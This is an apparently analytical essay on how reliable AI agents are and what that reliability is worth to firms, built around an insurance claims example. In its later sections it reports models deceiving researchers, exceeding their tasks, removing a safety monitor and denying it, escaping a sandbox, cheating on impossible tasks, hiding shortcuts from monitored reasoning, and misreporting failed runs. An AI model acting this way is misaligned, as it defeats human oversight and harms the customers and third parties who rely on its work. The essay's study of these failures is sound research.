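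A benchmark's reference answers can also be wrong. The Princeton researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Agents scored higher on the corrected set, and their confidence looked better calibrated, because confident, correct answers had been marked wrong on the faulty tasks.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined recorded passes on a benchmark of long professional tasks. They checked whether the grader gave the same result when rerun, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether its report of success was true and whether the score held up over five runs. Only 19 of 84 passes (23%) met all four conditions, compared with 42% of 180 passes on a second benchmark. The remaining passes were not necessarily false, since a pass also fell short if the researchers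 couldn't rerun the grader or if the agent succeeded on only some runs. Still, the figures suggest that a firm should inspect a sample of passes as well as the failures.

### When test conditions differ from use

Benchmarks often contain unusually difficult tasks. *CoworkerBench* accepted only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, and *Humanity's First Exam* kept only questions that at least one model in a group had answered incorrectly. This selection helps distinguish between strong models, but the resulting scores do not measure how often an agent fails in ordinary work. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of easy questions correctly, and an agent with that success rate on each of 20 independent steps would complete all of them 64% of the time. An insurer's routine steps may well be easier than questions chosen because models got them wrong, in which case 64% would be too low.

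Three runs on an identical screen can also overstate how reliably an agent will work when customers use different phones, forms and wording. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the appearance of the computer screen, in ways irrelevant to the tasks, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5 also did slightly worse, but the drop was not statistically significant, and Kimi hardly changed.

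The software around a model also matters. On *CoworkerBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded every time on 24% of tasks with the benchmark's own agent software and on 11% with Devin, a commercial agent. Devin ran the model at a lower reasoning effort, so the software may not explain the whole difference. An insurer that buys an agent because of its model's published score may be getting different software or settings from those tested.

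The most relevant test runs the model, instructions and software that the insurer plans to use on a random sample of its own recent claims. The insurer can let the agent process new claims while staff continue to make the decisions, and then compare the two. Staff make mistakes too, so someone has to review the disagreements. The results apply only to the version tested and to claims like those in the sample. They are no longer reliable after a model update or a change in the policy wording, and a quick retest that finds no failures in 300 claims can rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

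## What reliability is worth to a firm

Once an insurer knows how often its claims pipeline succeeds, it can work out what that success rate is worth. The expected profit per claim is

*PV* − (1 − *P*)*L* − *c*,

where *P* is chain success, *V* is the value of a good result, *L* is the average loss from a bad one and *c* is the cost of running the agents.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a correctly settled claim saves the insurer $10 of staff time, a wrongly settled one costs it $50 in complaints and corrections, and a run costs $1. The profit per claim is then 60*P* − 51 dollars, which is zero when *P* is 85%. In general, the insurer breaks even when

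*P* = (*L* + *c*) ÷ (*V* + *L*).

If the pipeline has 20 equally reliable, independent steps, each step needs a success rate of 99.2% for the insurer to break even. At 99.0% the insurer loses about $1.93 per claim, and at 99.5% it earns about $3.28. The insurer would lose 93 cents per claim with the 99.0% agent even if the agent were free. It could pay up to $4.28 per run for the 99.5% agent without losing money.

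An insurer whose agent is below the break-even point will leave the claims to its staff, so raising the per-step success rate from 95% to 99% is worth nothing to it. Just above the break-even point, each further tenth of a percentage point adds about $1 per claim. The pipeline's value rises smoothly from zero at that point, but the amount the insurer would pay for a small improvement jumps. Its use of the agent also jumps, from no runs to 1,000 a day for an insurer with 1,000 daily claims. Unlike the steep rise of pay with skill in Kremer's model, these jumps don't depend on firms bidding for scarce workers. Firms have different break-even points, so total demand for a model grows more smoothly than any one firm's demand.

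The 85% figure holds however the errors are distributed, but the 99.2% figure assumes that steps fail independently. If failures cluster on the same claims, a lower average success rate per step is enough to reach 85%.

Rare, expensive failures raise the break-even point by raising *L*, the average loss per failure. If one failure in a hundred costs $3,000 instead of $50, *L* rises from $50 to $79.50, and the required chain success rate rises from 85% to 90%. The 99.5% agent then earns only 46 cents per claim.

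An agent close to the break-even point is also expensive to test. A theorem in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives how many expert evaluations are enough to show that an AI system meets a firm's quality standard. This number grows with the inverse square of the margin, the gap between the system's error rate and the highest rate the firm allows. If the insurer allows 15% of claims to fail, the margin is 5.5 percentage points for the 99.5% agent and 13 points for a 99.9% agent. The better agent would need only about a sixth as many evaluations, so extra reliability also lowers the cost of testing.

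### Cheap checks and cheap mistakes

A human check can make a less reliable agent profitable. Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each result, at a cost of $1.50, and catches 90% of the bad ones. Staff then settle the claims the reviewer catches by hand, and the insurer loses only the cost of the run and the check on them. The profit per claim becomes 15*P* − 7.5 dollars, so the insurer breaks even at a chain success rate of 50%, or 96.6% per step.

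A lower cost of failure has a similar effect. If a bad result costs $2 instead of $50, the insurer needs no check and breaks even at 25% chain success, or 93.3% per step. The table compares the profit per claim in the three cases.

| Per-step success rate | Chain success | *L* = $50, no check | *L* = $50, with check | *L* = $2, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | −$29.49 | −$2.12 | $1.30 |
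| 99.0% | 82% | −$1.93 | $4.77 | $6.81 |
| 99.5% | 90% | $3.28 | $6.07 | $7.86 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $7.81 | $7.20 | $8.76 |

With the check, raising the success rate from 99.0% to 99.5% adds $1.30 per claim to a pipeline that already makes money, whereas without it the same improvement determines whether the insurer uses the pipeline at all. The check moves the jump in willingness to pay to a much lower success rate, which a good agent may have passed long ago.

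Above about 99.8% reliability per step, the review costs the insurer more than it saves. The review is also worth less when the reviewer is inattentive. If the reviewer catches only half of the bad results, the break-even point is 98.8% per step, close to where it was without any review.

### Why firms automate several steps at once

The profit formula treats the pipeline as a single purchase. In practice, a firm also chooses which steps to give to AI, and the value of automating one step depends on whether people or AI do the others.

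In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply, as in Kremer's model. When a machine takes over a task at a given quality, the worker has more time for each remaining task and does it better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. For example, if agents extract the facts from a claim, a claims handler has more time to decide whether an exclusion applies.

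An invented example shows how this leads firms to adopt machines in bundles. A worker has three tasks, and the quality of each is the square root of the share of the day spent on it. A perfect product is worth $100. If the worker spends a third of the day on each task, each has a quality of 0.58 and the product is worth $19. Suppose a machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.8.

| Tasks done by machine | Quality of each remaining manual task | Value of the product | Gain from the last machine |
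|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | $19 | – |
| 1 | 0.71 | $40 | $21 |
| 2 | 1 | $64 | $24 |

If each machine costs $22, a firm loses money by buying one but makes a small profit by buying two. At that price, it would buy no machines until their quality reached about 0.795, and would then buy two at once, even if quality had improved gradually for years.

Partial automation can also raise the worker's income. With two machines, an improvement in the remaining task is worth almost twice as much as before, because the qualities of the other two tasks now multiply to 0.64 instead of 0.33. If the machines cost $10 each, a self-employed worker's income rises from $19 to $44. An employee might get less of the gain, and a worker whose last task goes to a machine gets none of it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk to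 each task separately, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* arrives at bundled adoption in a different way, through the time that people spend checking. In its model, a firm has three ways to get a step done:

- **By hand.** A person does the step without AI.
- **With AI help.** A person prompts the AI and checks its output, repeating this until the output is right. If each attempt takes *t* minutes of the person's time and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is *t*/*q*.
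- **Inside an AI chain.** The AI does several steps in a row, and a person checks only the last output. If checking that output takes *t* minutes, the expected time is *t* divided by the product of the success rates of all the steps in the chain.

Lengthening a chain lowers its chance of success without adding another check. The paper gives a three-step example, shown here with times in minutes.

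| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking, per attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm picks the faster method for each step separately, a person does steps 1 and 2 by hand and uses AI for step 3, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the last output, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI does step 2 in this case even though a person can do that step by hand in about half the time it takes with AI help.

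Chaining only steps 2 and 3 would take 14.8 minutes, longer than the 10.4 minutes they take separately. The AI does step 1 well, but a person takes 25 minutes to check it. Step 2 belongs in the chain because it connects step 1 to step 3, which a person can check in four minutes.

This chain fails about three times out of four. The firm can tolerate that under the model's assumptions that the person notices every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. If the person missed 10% of bad outputs, only 78% of accepted results would be good, according to the retry formula. A systematic error at step 2 would make the retries useless. The model also has no equivalent of *L*, the loss from an error that nobody catches, so it suits tasks like drafting a report better than tasks like sending payments.

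The order of the steps matters too. The paper compares two arrangements of the same four steps, of which the AI does two fairly well and two badly. When the steps it does well alternate with those it does badly, the firm does best by using no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. When the two it does well are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check, which cuts the time to about 24 minutes. An earlier version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* uses teaching as an example. A lecturer can give the AI a block of preparation, such as background research and slides, and check it once. A tutor does similar work in small pieces between exchanges with a student, so can hand over less at a time.

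Gains from better AI are therefore uneven. In the paper's two-step example, an AI of quality *α* has a success rate of *α* on the easy step and *α*¹¹ on the hard one.

- Below an *α* of 0.5, the firm uses no AI, and the work takes 14 minutes.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easy step, and the time falls slowly to 10.3 minutes.
- Above 0.92, it chains both steps, and the time falls quickly to 4 minutes at an *α* of 1.

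At the second threshold, the time saved by raising *α* by 0.01 jumps from about 3 seconds to about 80. A firm that measured this saving just below the threshold would greatly underestimate how much time a slightly better model could save.

Over a longer period, the firm can also redesign jobs. In the model, a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, and the firm pays that wage even while the worker does simple tasks. A university pays a professor's wage while she wipes the board, because finding someone else to do it in the middle of a lecture would cost more. An automated step inside a chain requires no human skill, so a more reliable agent can save the firm money by making the job simpler as well as shorter.

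Data on how people use AI fit the model. The steps that AI does tend to be consecutive, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. A language model put many of the steps in order, but the same patterns appear in business processes that practitioners had documented. The data don't prove that saving on checks is the reason for these patterns.

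In both models, a firm can't decide what to automate by looking at one step at a time, and gradual progress in AI can lead to sudden changes in how firms work. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker's time links the steps, so automating one step can improve any other step the worker does, wherever it comes in the sequence. In the chain model, a shared check links the steps, so they have to be next to each other. Poor AI work lowers the quality of the final product in Gans and Goldfarb's model, but only adds attempts in the chain model. An insurer is closer to the first case if its mistakes reach customers, and closer to the second if it reliably catches them.

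### What employers accept

Few employers publish the standard AI work has to meet, but the research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round of tests with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

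A score of 65% can be worth much less than 65% of a finished job, as one failure shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion, and someone who checked it would have had to repeat part of the work. Such a result has no *V* in the profit formula. It is worth only the time it saves the person who corrects it, and that could be negative.

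Newer models also fell short in Hong's November test, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capability. However, these tests cover only a few tasks at one organisation, and many firms have more routine work.

Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates this step in its daily work. That success rate is probably good enough for charts because a researcher can see a bad one at a glance and ask for another, but it would be far too low for an unchecked claims pipeline.

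*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of ordinary jobs, tested 41 models on more than 12,000 examples of text-based work drawn from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. People with experience in each job gave over 60,000 ratings of how a manager would judge the results. The table shows how the success rate depends on the standard.

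| Standard, with no edits needed | Share of results that met it |
|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% |

Raising the acceptance threshold from the lowest level to the highest cuts the success rate by more than half. The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose by about ten percentage points between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. A firm's choice of threshold can therefore matter more than whether it upgrades to the next year's model.

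Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, the best models will produce minimally sufficient work 88% to 97% of the time on most tasks by 2030. They expect near-perfect success at an average worker's standard to take until about 2035. If each of 20 independent steps succeeded 97% of the time, the whole chain would succeed 54% of the time. In the insurance example, a 54% success rate is just enough to make money with a human check and far too low without one.

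This comparison probably makes pipelines look worse than they are. Most tasks in the study take a person between one and ten hours, while a single step of a claim is much simpler, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. On the other hand, each task came with all the necessary information, which a firm would have to collect. The ratings are also workers' guesses about a manager's opinion, not decisions by employers with money at stake.

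Success in the study also fell surprisingly little with length, from 60% to about 53% for tasks that take a person ten times as long. If that held for a firm's own work, an agent given a whole job would be much more likely to succeed than one given a chain of ten separate tasks, each with a 60% success rate, because all ten would succeed less than 1% of the time. But the models had to answer in at most 700 words. A task that takes a person two days and ends in a one-page memo may give a model fewer chances to go wrong than one would expect from the hours involved.

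### When firms buy on price

For a firm that can catch errors cheaply, or that loses little from them, a less reliable model may be the better purchase. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If an agent reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 at each of the 20 steps, a claim costs 88 cents. A model at a tenth of the price would save the insurer 79 cents per claim.

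The less a failure costs, the more reliability the insurer should be willing to give up for that saving. If a failure costs $50 and there is no check, each percentage point of chain success is worth 60 cents, so the cheaper model can be at most 1.3 points worse. With the check, a point is worth 15 cents and the cheaper model can be up to 5.3 points worse. If a failure costs only $2, it can be up to 6.6 points worse.

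For low-value work, the expensive model may not be worth using however reliable it is. If sorting an email correctly is worth 50 cents and an error costs nothing, an agent that costs 88 cents per email loses money even if it never fails. One that costs 9 cents makes money if it succeeds more than 18% of the time. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the market as a whole: many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Their benchmark therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate, and concentrates on work such as chip design and finance. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for long, difficult or complex tasks, but judges that for most purposes it is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5.

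The cheapest alternatives are often open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run them. A firm can run such a model on its own machines or use whichever provider charges least. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

How much a delay of that length matters depends on how hard the steps are. If the same lag applied to other work, and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, an open-weight model's horizon would be between a third and a quarter as long as the leader's. Under a constant hazard rate, it would fail about 3.5 times as often as the leader on a short step. Suppose a failed claim costs $2 and the open-weight model saves the insurer 79 cents per claim. If the leading model fails at 0.2% of steps, the open-weight model's extra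 failures cost about $1.10 per claim, so the leading model is the better purchase. If the steps are easier and the leading model fails at only 0.05% of them, the extra failures cost about 29 cents per claim, and the insurer should buy the open-weight model.

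## Which model traits the market selects

Developers earn more from models that many firms choose, so they have a reason to build more models like them. A trait can spread this way without anyone planning it. If failures cost firms as much as the insurance examples suggest, one might expect the spread of pipelines to make models steadier and more careful. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Firms that run pipelines lose most from rare, very bad outcomes.
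2. They can observe those outcomes when they choose a model.
3. Developers can train models for what buyers observe.
4. The traits that earn a model good reliability scores are the traits buyers want.

If all four hold, the market should favour five traits in particular.

| Trait | In the claims pipeline | How a buyer could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent makes the same decision each time it sees the same claim | Repeat claims and compare the results |
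| Following instructions | It reads dates day first when the insurer tells it to | Check outputs against the instructions |
| Staying within authority | It never orders a payment that nobody has approved | Compare its actions with its permissions |
| Admitting uncertainty | It reports that "03/04" could mean two dates | Compare its stated confidence with its results |
| Stopping when unsure | It passes the claim to a person | Count the handovers and check how many were necessary |

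Buyers want different amounts of each trait. In the earlier break-even example, a correctly settled claim is worth $10 to the insurer and a wrong one costs $50. If an agent has a chance *s* of being right, finishing the claim earns the insurer an average of 10*s* − 50(1 − *s*) dollars, and handing it to staff earns nothing. The agent should hand over the claim whenever *s* is below 83%. For a second insurer that loses only $2 on a wrong result, the threshold is 17%. An agent cautious enough for the first insurer would hand over far too many of the second one's claims, unless the buyer can adjust the agent's caution.

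### When the tail costs more than routine mistakes

Suppose a pipeline makes a $50 mistake on 10% of claims and a much larger one on one claim in 10,000. The routine mistakes cost an average of $5 per claim, so the rare ones cost more in total only if each costs more than $50,000. If a better model cuts routine mistakes to 1% of claims and leaves the rare ones unchanged, that threshold drops to $5,000. Progress on routine work therefore increases the share of a firm's losses that comes from rare mistakes.

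A firm can also limit the size of its worst losses. Allianz gives its Nemo agents only small claims and leaves payment to a human, so a single mistake can't cost much. An agent that can delete a customer database has no such limit. The firm's size also matters, because a large insurer can average its losses over many claims, whereas a small firm that one loss could bankrupt should pay extra to avoid it.

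Firms publish little about what their agents' mistakes cost them, so the premise that tail losses dominate is inferred from arithmetic like this. It is more plausible for agents with wide permissions than for those doing small, capped jobs.

### Rare failures that most buyers never see

If a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 runs, a buyer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no disaster. Out of 1,000 such buyers, roughly 95 see at least one and may conclude that the model is ten times worse than it is.

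Comparing two models is just as hard. Suppose a rival fails once in 1,000 runs, ten times as often as the better model. A buyer who runs each model 1,000 times sees more failures from the worse model about 60% of the time, the same number from both 37% of the time, and more from the better model 4% of the time. If the rival is only twice as bad, the buyer sees the same number from both about 76% of the time, nearly always zero. Buyers who see no difference choose on price, so most buyers pay a developer nothing extra for halving the rate of disasters.

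A large buyer learns more about rare failures once the model is in use. If the model fails on one claim in 10,000, an insurer with 1,000 claims a day would see a failure about every ten days, though each one would cost it money. A firm with 1,000 claims a year would wait ten years on average, far longer than it is likely to keep the same model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month.

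Buyers might get around this problem by looking for smaller lapses that occur more often. An agent that makes a ruinous payment without approval once in 10,000 runs may take a minor action without approval once in 100 runs, which would happen about ten times in 1,000 test runs. This works only if minor lapses predict serious ones. Buyers would also need to test the right trait, since in *CoworkerBench* general capability was a poor predictor of which models kept confidences.

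### Harm to people outside the sale

In the profit formula, *L* includes only what the buyer loses. If an agent refuses a valid $400 claim and the customer never appeals, the customer loses $400 and the insurer keeps it. The insurer has no financial reason to prefer a model that makes fewer of these mistakes, unless a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes it pay.

Some of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the buyer or the developer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports Meta's disclosure that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. An outside testing company had misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access. No Meta customer could have discovered this by testing a product, and none lost money from it. US lawmakers responded to this and similar incidents at Anthropic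 and OpenAI by pressing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Buyers' choices can't replace such rules, because the people harmed aren't the ones choosing the model.

### What developers can train for

Developers seem able to improve traits they measure. *Reward Hacking* summarises tests in which Anthropic gave models tasks with no honest solution and counted how often they cheated to pass. The newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated less in every condition.

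| Share of impossible tasks on which the model cheated | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Tasks on a computer desktop | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Desktop tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating on desktop tasks by about 70%, while Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it. Mythos Preview, the newer model, was therefore both better at following instructions and less inclined to cheat. It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic's training for these traits caused the differences, but the tests alone don't establish that.

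OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can't always get every trait at once. According to Gangwar, people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

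OpenAI cited its own safety standard as the reason for the decision. But a firm running pipelines would also reject an agent that lies and oversteps its authority, so a purely commercial developer might have made the same decision to protect its reputation. The legal pressure at the time came partly from bills that Congress had not passed. The decision is clear evidence that OpenAI selects against these traits before any buyer sees a model, but weak evidence of its motive.

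The motives are easier to tell apart in an earlier decision, OpenAI's pause in August of some work on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Strong hacking ability does not make an insurance pipeline less reliable, so an insurer would probably not have asked for the pause.

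*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the pause also hurt it competitively. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells to many of the same customers, had insisted days earlier that its safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down. If customers' demands had determined whether to pause, the two companies would probably have acted alike. Safety policy is therefore the best explanation of the August pause, although both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may dislike security incidents too.

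### OpenAI's written rules

In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version has five values, which include several of the candidate traits: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that care includes "doing work people can rely on". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new guidance on asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, supporting human oversight, and not getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action to another agent. The delegation rule matters in a pipeline, where an agent without permission to pay a claim might otherwise ask one that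 has it.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason for the revision. As models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. This serves customers and safety alike, so the stated reason can't show which of the two mattered more. Other details are more informative:

- **Commerce.** Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes. This suits a company with many kinds of customer.
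- **Law.** Mowshowitz observes that the rules only OpenAI can set now put more emphasis on protecting private information and obeying applicable laws.
- **Safety policy.** The absolute prohibitions did not change, and the section on supporting oversight and shutdown is new.

One change went the other way, moving a principle about controlling and reporting side effects from the level that only OpenAI can set to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports that Claude Opus analyzed the change and found no practical difference. In any case, a firm that wants its agents to stay within narrow limits should state those limits itself.

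The revised Spec may also create a conflict between catching mistakes in instructions and producing consistent output, both of which a pipeline needs. An agent that works out what people really want can catch a mistake such as a date format that doesn't fit the country. But its guesses may differ between runs, and the next agent may depend on a literal, fixed format. A firm would have to measure whether the new guidance makes agents more or less consistent.

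A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a trained model will have the corresponding trait. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin writes that, a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### When training rewards the appearance of reliability

Developers shape agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish careful work from work that only looks careful, training makes both more likely.

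Google found a small example. A penalty for shortcuts in one training run had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

- Words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent.
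- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its work got worse. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra cheating. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any product.

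*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether training can make a model more likely to do what its grader rewards. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader would reward.

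The difference would not show in a test where the grader rewards what the user wants, as in most well-made benchmarks. It would show in a pipeline with an imperfect automatic check, because the agent would satisfy the check in ways that harm the customer. The experiment used an older model and a run without safety training, so it shows what reinforcement learning can produce, not how today's products behave.

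*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A much cruder calculation than the framework's illustrates the idea. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training attempts, split evenly between kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a skill specific to one of them is practised in 10,000 attempts, but with 1,000 kinds it is practised in only 100. A strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out what the grader rewards, is practised in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

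Careful work is also a general strategy, because rereading the instructions and checking the result help with almost any task. Varied training could therefore spread those habits just as widely. Which strategy spreads should depend on how often graders reward something other than good work. If the grading is sound, the framework's prediction about variety gives no reason to expect less reliable agents.

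Even an accurate grader can favour the wrong trait if its scoring doesn't match the buyer's costs. Many benchmarks give 1 point for a correct result and 0 for anything else, so an agent that stops scores the same as one that is wrong. On 100 hard claims with a 30% chance of success each, an agent that always finishes scores 30 points and one that hands them all over scores none. But the insurer gains $10 from each correct result and loses $50 from each wrong one, so it would lose $3,200 with the first agent and nothing with the second. A test that subtracted five points for a wrong result would match this insurer's costs and give developers who trained for it a reason to produce agents that stop.

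### How better tests and incident reports help

People found all of these problems by comparing a model's apparent conduct with other evidence. Google looked at the solutions as well as the reasoning, and OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra in internal tests before its planned release. A second source of information can make selection much more accurate. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, of which 10 are careful. All 10 pass a test, but so do 9 careless versions that have learned to satisfy its grader. Of the versions that pass, 47% are therefore careless. Repeating the same test would not lower that share, but a second test that used different evidence and screened out 80% of those nine would reduce it to about 15%.

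Developers can also see far more runs than any one buyer. If a thousand firms each run a model 1,000 times, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 failures across the million runs, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers incident response and disclosure, among other topics.

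Public records help buyers who can't see such data. The OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers a danger that OpenAI identified before releasing the model, when no buyer could have tested for it. But a list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate. Ten reports about a popular model may reflect a lower rate than one report about a model that few firms use, and a firm can compare the rates only if it knows roughly how many times each model has been run.

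Monitoring and reporting also miss failures that nobody recognises. By the end of Google's run, a monitor that caught only the shortcuts mentioned in a model's reasoning would have missed 36% of all shortcuts, however many runs it covered. The reply is therefore strongest for failures that leave an independent trace, such as an unauthorised payment in a bank statement, and weaker for failures such as a polite letter that refuses a valid claim.

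### Price, speed and bold attempts

Firms that lose little from failures often buy the cheaper model. They may also prefer an agent that always finishes its task, since each handover to staff takes up time the firm hoped to save.

Competition between developers rewards early release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. But OpenAI also says that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and in November it proposed shared limits partly for that reason. Testing for rare failures delays release. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, and at ten minutes each, grading them would take 30 people about a month. Rivals who skip this testing reach customers a month earlier, and few customers could tell a tested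 model from an untested one.

In best-shot research tasks, such as searching for a proof that a computer can check, an agent that tries unlikely ideas is worth more than one that stops when unsure. AI companies use their own models for research, so they have a reason to value this trait even if their customers in insurance don't. A single model may be able to serve both groups if users can tell it how much risk to take. Anthropic's tests suggest that such instructions work much better on some models than on others. If these instructions don't work well enough, the market is more likely to split between cautious models for routine pipelines and bolder ones for research than to settle on one set of traits.

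### Many firms on one model

When buyers want the same traits, most of them may choose the same model. If 100 insurers have similar costs and read the same published scores, a small lead is enough for all of them to choose the leading model. Each insurer then gets the steadiest model available, but their failures coincide.

Suppose that each of the 100 insurers uses a different model, and that each model independently mishandles 1% of new kinds of claim. On average, one insurer mishandles any given new kind, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in ten million. If all 100 then switch to a single model that mishandles 0.5% of new kinds, the average falls by half, but all 100 insurers now fail together on one new kind of claim in 200.

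| | 100 independent models | One better model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for each insurer | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average number of insurers that fail | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least ten fail together | Below 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 |

Economists and computer scientists call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing one crop everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can do harm even without a sudden shock. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own evaluators, who make independent mistakes, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators, and each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, the two firms together can make worse hires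 than if both had used people. This is because the second firm to hire chooses from the remaining applicants using a ranking with the same mistakes, whereas its own evaluators would have added new information about them.

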